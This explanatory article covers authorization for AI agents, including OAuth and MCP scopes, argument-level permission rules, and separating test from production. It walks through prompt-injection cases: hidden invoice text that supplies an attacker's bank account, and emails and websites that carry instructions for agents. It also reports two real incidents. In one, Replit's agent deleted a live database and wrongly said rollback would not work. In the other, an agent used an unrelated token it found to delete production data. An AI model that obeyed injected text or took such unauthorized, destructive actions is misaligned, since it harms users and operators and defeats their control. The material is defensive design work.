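# Authorization for autonomous AI agents: scopes, skills, delegation ceilings, separation of duties and credential expiry

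## What it means to authorize an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out. Some of those actions are trivial, such as opening a file, but others send money or delete records. Authorizing an agent means deciding which actions it may take, on whose behalf and until when. Computer security researchers have studied the same decision for about sixty years, first for people and the programs they ran. Agent authorization uses most of the same vocabulary and has several of the same unsolved problems.

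An agent works in a loop. Its software gives the model a list of tools, such as one that queries a database or sends an email, with the name, description and inputs of each. The model produces a structured request to use one of them, the software executes the request, and the result joins the text from which the model picks its next step. On this basis, South (2025) distinguishes agents from older software in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, while an agent acts on decisions its model reaches at run time.

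An administrator can read an ordinary program's code and list the files and services it will need, but an agent's user states only a goal. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant asked to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or upload them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but uploading gives the records to another company, and nobody chose between the methods when the task began. The agent may also learn that it needs one file only after reading another. Wei and Xiong argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) that the agent itself generates the requests its authority has to cover. Whoever authorizes the agent must therefore set limits before knowing what steps it will take.

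### Who is asking, and what is allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. The requester is a principal, meaning a person, organisation, agent or service that can receive authority and be held accountable for its use. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the principal "the unit of accountability". A principal proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or a certificate.

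Confirming an agent's identity does not determine what it is allowed to do. A payments system can verify that a request comes from the company's own agent without establishing whether that agent may pay this supplier this sum. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that the model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which another component must approve or reject.

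According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, secret strings that give access to anyone who holds them, and the rest let agents use human employees' credentials. When agents share a key, nobody can tell from the log which one acted.

An agent's tool list determines which tools it can invoke, while a permission allows one operation on one kind of resource under stated conditions. Removing a tool from the list stops the agent from invoking it, but a payments tool that stays on the list accepts any amount and any payee unless something checks the inputs.

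### The parties and OAuth

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in order of authority. The user comes first and starts the work with a request. The operating organisation comes second. It configures the agent, supplies its credentials and sets policy, and it can forbid what a user asks for. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, and it may hand parts to sub-agents, which rank below it. The tools come last. If a clerk has an agent process supplier invoices, the clerk is the user and the company is the operator. The main agent might pass scanned pages to a sub-agent that extracts the text, and the invoice archive and the payments system are tools. In a sound arrangement, authority only narrows as it passes down this chain. Tools also send text back up the chain, and that text may come from a stranger.

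Most deployed systems pass permissions between these parties using OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another service without sharing a password. The application requesting access is called the client, and South treats the agent as a client. An authorization server authenticates the user, records what the user agrees to, and issues an access token, a credential for limited use that lists what its holder may do in short text labels called scopes. The client attaches the token to each request. The resource server, which holds the data or performs the operation, checks the token before responding. In the 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting models to tools, tool servers act as resource servers. South recommends that they leave decisions about access to a dedicated authorization server, so that a company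 can manage permissions in one place.

Practice lags well behind the standard. In a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, Wei and Xiong found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper underlie nearly every later proposal for agents. Least privilege means that each program and each user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object and does not rely on a remembered answer after the underlying authority has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse any action by default unless a rule permits it.

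Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, but what an agent's job requires depends on its plan. Wei and Xiong point out that permissions that exactly fit the hosted-service route in Zhou and Zhang's example are still excessive, because the local route needed no disclosure. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), however, argues that software can compute a permission set for each task, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text. Companies assign permissions by job role, it argues, because nobody could reset an employee's access for each new task. The two positions are partly compatible, since the text of a task can set an outer limit on permissions even when the agent's route is unknown. That limit is fairly clear for "draft payments for these invoices" but not for "find out why this supplier is unhappy".

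Complete mediation needs an enforcement point, a component that intercepts requested actions and can block them. A written instruction to the model is not an enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues grant that training and careful instructions make forbidden requests rarer, but say they leave the model to police itself. An enforcement point close to the model can use the task and the reasoning behind a request, but calls may bypass it. One at the resource is hard to bypass, but often has no information beyond a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore favour several layers of checks. One action may also need several permissions, since the right to read a document does not include the right to send it anywhere.

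### The confused deputy

A program can do damage even when its credentials are valid and the permission check works. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was kept in a directory named SYSX and let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it a licence to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

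Every check worked, but the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the engineers who licensed it, and it could not mark which authority a given write relied on. A list of protected file names would not have helped for long, because SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has no capability for the billing records cannot pass one.

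An agent is a deputy in the same position because it holds the company's credentials, acts for a user and reads text from outsiders. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this combination by placing instructions in data that the agent will read, and the model follows them. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payments tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that an outsider's text prompted the call.

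This can happen without the model malfunctioning. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, a file containing a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The file also contained a sixth problem that a person looking at the page could not see, and both assistants solved it correctly. Criminals use the same trick. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes otherwise ordinary invoice fraud that another firm, Sublime Security, saw in October 2026. The emails asked financial controllers for about $88,000 and contained hidden instructions for any agent reading them.

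Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data in separate channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and makes no inherent distinction between commands and data. The article describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. Filters and training lower the success rate of attacks, but Surapani and colleagues argue that even a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, since an attacker can try again.

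David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is safe, but taken literally it would disable an invoice agent. A supplier has no right to draft payments in its customer's system, so the agent would lose that right when it opened the first invoice. Useful agents need some authority that the parties supplying their information lack, and designers have to decide how much.

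### The intersection rule

When an agent acts for a user, its effective authority is the overlap of four sets:

*effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ O ∩ G*

*U* is the user's authority, which covers everything the user may access or do. *A* is the permissions the agent holds in its own right, and *O* is what the organisation's policy allows. *G* is the task grant, the record by which the user gives the agent part of the user's authority for one task. An action is allowed only if it belongs to all four.

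Large systems already apply part of this rule. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the effective permission of an application acting for a user as the overlap of what the two may do. Even if an administrator lets an application update every profile in a company, an employee who runs it cannot edit a colleague's. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates this with document access. Bob may read finance and administration files, and a summarizing agent may read finance and engineering files. Through the agent, Bob can read only finance and public files, which reduces his access from three of the five test documents to two. The common shortcut is impersonation, in which the agent receives the user's token. The effective permission is then *U*, and an attacker who controls the agent has everything the user has.

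Agents that run without a user are harder to authorize because *U* is missing. Microsoft has a separate class of permission for such applications, which only administrators and certain owners can approve. Red Hat's demonstration rejects agents that run without a user.

The rule also limits prompt injection. Wei and Xiong prove that no text in the agent's data can cause an effect outside the grant, provided that the grant reaches the enforcement point through a signed channel, that every effect passes through such a point, and that the effects each call can have are known at that point. Text can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes. The guarantee also weakens when a restriction is lost between systems. For example, "Send this summary to Alice" may become "may send mail" in a token, and the next system may check only that the token is valid. Each check then passes,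 but together they permit more than anyone intended.

### The accounts-payable agent

At 10:00 a clerk gives an accounts-payable agent a task that ends at 11:00. The grant lets the agent read 40 supplier invoices and draft payments of up to €5,000 each and €20,000 in total. The agent is not allowed to release any payment, which means causing money to leave the account.

Suppose the other three sets are these. The clerk may read all supplier invoices and draft payments of up to €10,000, but may not release them. An administrator gave the agent's account on the finance system broad access, so it can read every invoice and draft and release payments of any size. Company policy bars software agents from releasing payments and bars everyone from paying a supplier whose bill is in dispute.

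| Requested action | User | Agent | Policy | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one of the 40 invoices at 10:05 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Draft €4,800 as the first payment | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Draft €6,200 | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Draft €3,000 after earlier drafts of €18,500 | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Draft €900 for one of the 40 invoices, now in dispute | yes | yes | no | yes | refused |
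| Read one of the 40 invoices at 10:40, after the clerk lost access to invoices at 10:30 | no | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| Release a drafted payment of €4,800 | no | yes | no | no | refused |

The last row shows the same problem as Hardy's compiler. A payments system that checked only the agent's account would let the clerk use the agent to release money that the clerk could not release directly. The dispute and the clerk's lost access show why a careful grant does not make the other sets redundant, because circumstances change after 10:00 and the grant does not. The €3,000 draft is well under the limit for a single payment, but it fails because it would bring the total to €21,500. The enforcement point has to keep a running total to catch this. Four drafts of the maximum size use up the whole allowance, however many of the 40 invoices remain.

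Suppose one invoice contains a hidden line giving a new bank account for the supplier, and the agent drafts a €4,800 payment to it. The draft goes through because the clerk may draft such a payment, the agent's account permits it, no policy forbids it, and the grant limits the amount but not the bank account. No money moves yet, because the agent cannot release the payment, but only a grant that also fixed the payee's bank account would have stopped the draft.

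## Scopes: which operations an agent may perform

A scope is the set of operations, resources and argument values that a grant or token covers. In the invoice task, the operation is drafting a payment and the resource is the company's finance system. The arguments are the amount, currency, invoice number and bank account that the agent fills in when it calls the drafting tool. In OAuth, a scope is a text label for such a set, and the operator of each service decides what its labels cover. A company can write the same permission at several levels of detail, and the level it picks determines which of the agent's mistakes the scope blocks.

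### The drafting permission in three forms

As an OAuth scope string, the clerk's permission is one label:

`payments:draft`

A token with this label lets the agent draft payments of any size to any account until the token expires. It prevents the agent from releasing money only if the finance system has a separate label for releases. Many apps also request much broader labels than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026), which examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace, gives the example of Slack's add-on for Google Drive, which requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files but only needs to create files or change their sharing settings. Canvas, a program for running courses, also requests full access to Google Drive but only reads files, so that a student can pick one to hand in.

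RFC 9396, an extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force added to OAuth in 2023, lets a client send structured data in place of a label or alongside it. Each object in the request must have a type. Optional standard fields name the actions and the servers, and whoever defines the type can add more fields. The authorization server must refuse an object whose type it does not recognize. For the clerk's task, the object could look like this:

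```json
{
  "type": "payment_draft",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["https://finance.example.com"],
  "invoice_batch": "friday-40",
  "max_each": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "5000.00"},
  "max_total": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "20000.00"}
}
```

The standard leaves the finance system's developers to define what the last three fields mean and to write the code that checks them. In return, the clerk can see the actual amounts on the consent screen.

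A limit on arguments applies to each tool call just before it runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a small language for such limits. A rule in that language names a tool and the conditions its arguments must meet, and any call that matches no rule fails. In a slightly simplified notation, the clerk's permission becomes:

```
allow draft_payment when {
  currency == "EUR" and amount ≤ 5000 and
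  ( (invoice == "A-101" and account == "account on file for A-101")
    or (invoice == "A-102" and account == "account on file for A-102")
    or ... )
}
```

The rule has one pair for each of the 40 invoices, so the hidden line with a new bank account no longer works. The account numbers have to come from the company's own supplier records, because a rule built from the invoices would include the attacker's number. The rule's conditions can also refer only to the arguments of the current call, so something else has to keep the running total.

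| Requested action | Scope string | Structured request | Argument rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft €4,800 to the supplier's account on file | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Draft €6,200 | allowed | refused | refused |
| Draft €4,800 to an account named in hidden text | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Draft €3,000 after earlier drafts of €18,500 | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Draft €2,000 a second time for the same invoice | allowed | allowed | allowed |
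| Release a drafted payment | refused | refused | refused |

The structured request could also list 40 bank accounts, but the clerk would then see 40 account numbers on the consent screen. None of the three forms stops the duplicate draft, because nobody thought to include a rule against duplicates.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent can call but don't check the argument values. It summarized the gap as "capability gating shipped, per-call authorization absent". Developers who want argument limits usually have to add them.

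### How MCP handles scopes

The Model Context Protocol's current authorization rules, dated 28 July 2026, use scope strings. Its *Authorization* (2026) does not build on RFC 9396. A limit such as €5,000 must therefore be enforced by the tool server or by a check in front of it.

A client first contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses the request and should specify which scopes it needs. The user then approves those scopes in a browser, and the resulting token works only for that tool server. If the server doesn't specify any scopes when it refuses, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes required for basic use, so if an operator publishes the full catalogue there, clients will request all of them.

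An agent that needs more scopes in the middle of a task can request them through an MCP procedure called step-up authorization. The server rejects the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists the missing scopes. The client adds them to the ones it requested earlier, asks for a new token that covers both, and retries the call a few times at most. A client acting for a user should attempt the step-up, while one acting on its own behalf may abort instead. The server should list all the missing scopes at once so that the user doesn't have to give approval several times for one operation.

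The July revision made clear that the client should keep its earlier scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says the change was made because agents' tasks can be long, span several systems and need further privileges as new information comes in. A client that requested only the newly named scopes could lose permissions it still needs. As a result, late in a long task, the token covers everything the agent has needed at any point, and the procedure has no step for giving up a scope. The client also rebuilds its request from the scopes it previously requested, which, read literally, would include any that the user had declined.

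A server may determine the required scopes from the arguments of a call. Suppose the finance server requires a second scope, `payments:draft-large`, for drafts above €5,000. When the agent tries to draft €6,200, the server reports the missing scope and the clerk sees an approval page. The clerk's own limit is €10,000, so the clerk can approve the request, and every later draft up to €10,000 then passes. This is fine if the clerk chose €5,000 as a convenient default, but if the clerk meant it as a firm limit, the approval has removed it. The two scopes don't record which the clerk meant.

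Servers must also recognize that a broader scope implies the narrower ones inside it. This rule works when scopes nest, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that they do not always nest. Two scopes can each be sufficient for a task, with no smaller scope that would do, and neither contains the other. For example, one scope might cover drafting payments and reading supplier addresses, and another drafting payments and reading past payments. An agent that only needs to draft payments can use either, and "least privilege" does not determine which it should get.

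### Choosing the plan before the permissions

All of this assumes that the agent has already settled on a way to do the task. Because permissions can fit an intrusive plan exactly and still be excessive, as with the records uploaded to a hosted service, Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They would have the agent look for one that meets this condition:

*π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G*

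Here *g* is the goal and *Π_q(g)* is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality *q*. *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set that the current grant provides. The agent should pick a plan that is good enough and requires only permissions in the current grant. When several plans qualify, it should weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, the resources it uses and the effort it requires from the user. When none qualifies, the agent can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user what they want.

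Suppose the clerk wants no invoice paid twice. The grant already allows the agent to compare the 40 invoices with one another and flag any that look alike. The agent could also export a year of past payments and compare the invoices against those, which would catch more duplicates but requires access the clerk never gave. The first plan is enough if the clerk only wants obvious duplicates caught. If the clerk wants certainty, no plan within the grant is enough, and the agent has to ask.

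So the argument depends heavily on *q*, which somebody has to set. If the agent's own model judges whether a plan is good enough, a model biased toward thorough work will tend to rate the modest plan inadequate and request more access. Plans can also be hard to rank, as when one needs sensitive files on the user's own machine and another sends harmless-looking data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang accept that sometimes the best a planner can do is present both. The agent may also need some access to find out what plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any larger request as a separate decision.

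The proposal also changes how researchers should test permission systems. Most tests fix the plan and measure how closely the permissions match it, so they cannot show whether a less intrusive plan was available.

### What gets lost between the policy and the token

A company can pick the right plan, write the right policy and still enforce the wrong one, as when permission to send one summary to Alice turns into a token for sending mail. With that token, the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this translation violates:

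*α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. *ℰ(M(P))* is everything those controls allow to happen. The function *α* restates these effects in the policy's terms, and *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires that the policy permit every effect the controls allow. Controls that also block some permitted actions still satisfy it, but they prevent some useful work.

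The restatement step, *α*, is easy to overlook. Suppose a payments tool receives a number and a currency code, while the policy sets its limit in euros. If the rule checks only that the number is at most 5,000, the agent can draft a payment of £5,000, which is more than €5,000. Each part works as its programmers intended, and the violation appears only when someone converts the call back into the policy's terms.

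A program can check the condition under fairly demanding assumptions. The policy and the description of each tool's effects must use a simple enough logical language, the restatement must err towards including too many effects, and the agent must have no unmonitored way to act. A limit on a total also requires checking whole sequences of actions. Zhou and Zhang propose supplying the descriptions through "effect contracts", which list what data a tool may read, where it may send it and what it may change. A contract that leaves out an effect gives false assurance, and contracts go out of date. If a tool's developer starts forwarding data to an outside service, the tool's name and arguments stay the same, but the old permission no longer covers what the tool does.

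### Picking the smallest set of labels

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses services' existing scopes. It lists the operations each scope permits, based on the service's public documentation, and places one scope below another when its operations are a subset of the other's. The names of scopes are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it permits fewer operations.

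The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and a solver chooses the labels that cover every call at the lowest total cost:

*minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)*

For each label *v*, *x(v)* is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 otherwise, and *cost(v)* is the number of operations the label permits. Suppose a finance system's label for reading invoices permits 6 operations, its label for drafting payments permits 4, and its label for everything permits 60. An agent that must read invoices and draft payments gets the two smaller labels, whose *cost* values add up to 10. A solver is necessary because labels overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. The user then approves any labels the agent does not yet have, once, for the session or permanently. The system holds the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that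 pass the check.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since a label that permits only "release payment" would score 1. The count also ignores whose data is involved, so a label for public calendar events scores the same as one for the user's own events. Zhu and colleagues say that others can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that they do not discuss whether the solver's answer is the only one, and where two sets of labels tie, the choice between them is arbitrary.

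Zhu and colleagues tested the system on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared the solver's choices with those of five language models given the same plan and documentation. The commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. The commercial models' errors were mostly requests for excess access, and they did worse when labels were deeply nested or a request spanned several applications. The models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

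The solver also found six connectors, the ready-made links between assistants and other services, that requested more access than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was described as read-only but had permission to change and delete messages. Its labels covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

The system added 1–6% to an agent's running time. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does not interfere with ordinary tasks, but they did not measure how many tasks were completed or how many attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that it does not stop an attack that uses a permitted tool with different arguments. On the clerk's task, it would correctly choose `payments:draft` but still allow a draft payment to the attacker's bank account.

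### Limiting the arguments

Progent covers that case. When a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first set of rules, before it has seen any outside data. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if it decides that they might. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old. If the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, whatever an attacker writes.

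Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The agent and the rule-writing model were both GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

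Without an attack, agents completed about as many tasks as before, or slightly fewer with some models, and under attack they completed more. A simpler defence in the same comparison ignored arguments and removed whole tools that the task did not seem to need. With it, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because it could only remove a tool or leave it fully open. This is fairly direct evidence that limits on arguments are worth adding.

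The 1.0% figure is not a test of the solver's guarantee, though, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in the main experiments, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low figure reflects how tightly the model wrote the rules and how well it resisted the planted text. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting. When the first set of rules was frozen, the figure was 2.5% and the agent completed fewer tasks than when updates were allowed. Human review reduced successful attacks to zero, but the experiment assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient, which largely explains the result.

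They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because no rule about necessary actions can exclude a choice that the task allows. Similarly, hidden text could lead an invoice agent to draft one supplier's payments first and use up the €20,000 before it drafts any for the others.

### Who should write the policy

Hand-written rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero, a better result than the model's own rules achieved. Zhu and colleagues object that writing rules by hand takes security expertise and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with an agent's varied tasks. Rules loose enough for every task let attacks through, while rules made for one task block the agent from doing the next. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), discussing an earlier version of Progent, points out that people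 also make mistakes.

Conseca, presented by Tsai and Bagdasarian in 2025, has a language model write a policy for each task. According to Zhou and Zhang, the model works only from context that the system's designers have marked as trusted, so an attacker's email should not influence the policy. Shi and colleagues object that no fixed procedure checks the model's output, so a policy that is too broad still takes effect. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that, in all such systems, telling a model to follow least privilege does not guarantee that it will. In their comparison, models regularly chose more privilege than they needed.

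A model also cannot derive every limit from the task. From "pay these invoices" it can work out that the agent needs the drafting tool, but the company sets the €5,000 limit, and the model can only guess it unless someone states it. A sensible division of labour is for people to write the few lasting limits and for a model to narrow them for each task. Progent supports this by applying an organisation's fixed prohibitions before any rules made for the task.

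Harder cases arise when the agent learns something during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent's current solver check stops this if the approver refuses the change. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that avoids the problem by fixing the task's maximum permissions before the agent reads any project files or tool output. This is safer but rules out some ordinary requests. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can know that the list involves reading other messages and posting to Slack.

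Zhou and Zhang suggest asking what each source of information is authorized to decide. A company directory can determine Alice's address, because the grant already permits sending to Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent would need a new permission, which a document cannot grant. The user could also authorize a manager's to-do list in advance to direct the agent within a set range of actions. In the invoice task, the supplier register, not the invoice, may determine which account to pay. This approach seems right to me, although it requires the system to track where each piece of information came from, even after a model has summarized it.

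### Too many consent requests

Each narrower scope may add another approval prompt for the user. Zhu and colleagues describe how current products handle this. Claude, when connected to a user's own tool servers, showed each call and its arguments for approval. OpenAI's Codex asked only about risky actions, such as using the network. Connectors ask only once, when the user sets them up. If an agent asked about every call, the clerk would see 40 prompts just to read the invoices, and people who face that many prompts stop reading them.

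Grouping operations under labels reduces the number of approval prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, and their system prompted the user on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One simulated user, played by a language model, saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation separately. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes expanded the agent's authority and needed approval. The two percentages measure different things, but both systems save the user effort by asking only when the agent's authority would grow.

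A further problem for companies is that each employee has to approve each tool server. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, calls repeated consent prompts one of the biggest complaints about MCP in companies and presents an extension that removes them. An administrator approves a server once for the whole organisation. When employees log in, the company's identity provider, the service that manages their accounts, vouches for them to each approved server. Their groups and roles determine what they can access. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic has built it into Claude.

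This gives security staff one place to set policy and one record of who has access. But a role describes what an employee may do all year, and the clerk's task needs much less than that. The extension supplies the user's authority and the organisation's policy for the intersection rule, but not the task grant. A company that adopts it still needs a way to limit the agent to 40 invoices and €20,000.

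Zhou and Zhang propose grouping an agent's requests by the decision the user has to make. If several tool calls carry out one thing the user has agreed to, the agent should not ask again for each call, and it should present related operations together in one clearly bounded request. The request should also explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists. The clerk would see a single screen at 10:00 with the batch of invoices and the two amounts, and the agent would ask again only if it needed something outside them.

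Even a single well-designed prompt needs someone present to answer it. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge that MCP's authorization assumes a person will approve access in a browser, but agents increasingly run in the cloud for users who are not present. They plan a standard way for servers to recognize such agents and for agents to pass narrower authority to sub-agents. Until then, if the invoice agent needs another scope at 10:40 and the clerk is at lunch, the request waits, and the task may end at 11:00 before anyone answers.

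## Environments and data classes as limits on permission

Company policy bars the accounts-payable agent from releasing payments because a release in the live finance system sends real money. Developers need to try the same release many times, and they can do so without harm in a test copy of the system with invented suppliers and a simulated bank. The operation and its arguments are identical in both systems, but the environment, the setting in which an action takes effect, is different. A permission can name an environment, such as test or production (the live system the business depends on), as well as an operation. It can also name a data class, a category of data with the same handling rules, such as public, internal or restricted.

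### Attribute-based access control

Rules that combine such conditions belong to attribute-based access control, or ABAC. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definition. Each request carries attributes, which are named values describing the requester, the object it wants to act on and sometimes the circumstances. An enforcement point checks these attributes and the requested operation against a policy, then allows or refuses the request. Two older methods are roughly special cases of ABAC. An access control list checks one attribute, the requester's identity, and role-based access control checks the requester's job role. Companies that rely on roles alone often end up creating a new role for every unusual combination of conditions.

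For the developers testing the invoice agent, a rule could look like this:

```
allow when
  agent       == "accounts-payable"  and
  operation   == "release_payment"   and
  environment == "test"              and
  data_class  == "synthetic"
```

Synthetic data are invented records. If the system refuses everything that no rule allows, the agent can release €4,800 to an invented supplier in the test copy, but it can't release any payment in production or in a test copy that contains real invoices. The clerk's task needs a different rule, which allows drafting in production on internal data.

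Hu and colleagues use "environment conditions" to mean facts such as the time, the user's location or the current threat level, which don't depend on the requester or the object. In the rule above, however, "test" is an attribute of the finance system that the agent calls. A clock supplies the time, but a person has to record which systems are production and keep the record correct. If developers connect the test copy to the real bank, an administrator can change its environment to "production", and the rule will then block releases without being edited. If the administrator forgets, the rule will keep allowing them. Hu and colleagues suggest recording who set each attribute and how recently anyone checked it, so that rules can take confidence in the attribute into account.

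### Separate credentials, accounts and networks

An environment label protects production only if it is correct and every request passes through the component that checks it. The correct label can be hard to find. On Replit, a service where people build and host apps with an AI agent, a developer may see the setting `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while working on a development copy. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, that setting describes Replit's own platform and does not affect which database the app uses. A rule that relied on it would treat the developer's work as production.

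Separating test systems from production limits an agent even if the software misclassifies its requests. If the test agent has a password that only the test system accepts, a mislabelled request to production still fails. If production has a separate cloud account, even the broadest token for the test account can't delete anything live. If the networks are separate, a program on a test machine can't reach the production database, whatever credential it finds. A single production credential left on a test machine can defeat the first two barriers.

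Separation also takes money and effort, since the company has to maintain two of everything and keep them similar enough for tests to be informative. ABAC remains useful inside each environment, where it can distinguish drafting from releasing, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the environments separate.

### Three production failures

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr says the agent destroyed 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. Replit gave each app one database for both development and live customers, so the connection the agent used for its ordinary work also reached production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the central facts. Fortune (2025) quotes a post in which he called the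 deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. The agent had told the user that a rollback would not work, but the user recovered the data manually.

Replit now gives each environment its own database connection. The agent can change the development database but can only read production data, through a read-only copy. By design, when a developer publishes an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the developer approves. The separation covers only databases that Replit manages, so a developer who stores a connection to another live database in the workspace can again let the agent change live data.

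In the second case, an agent used a credential made for a different job. On 24 April 2026, the agent was working in a staging environment, or test copy, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains through Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume that turned out to hold the production database and its backups.

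Crane and Railway disagree about which limit was missing. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, but that the token the agent used covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts could be partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but Crane needed one for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production, and it would also have needed a limit on operations to stop the agent. Abdelwahab lists only limits on where a token works, apart from permissions that users grant to outside apps.

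Railway also delayed deletions made through its web dashboard by 48 hours, but the agent unintentionally bypassed this safeguard by using the programming interface, where deletions were immediate. Railway has since applied the delay to both. It also recovered the database, although more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still had no answer about whether recovery was possible.

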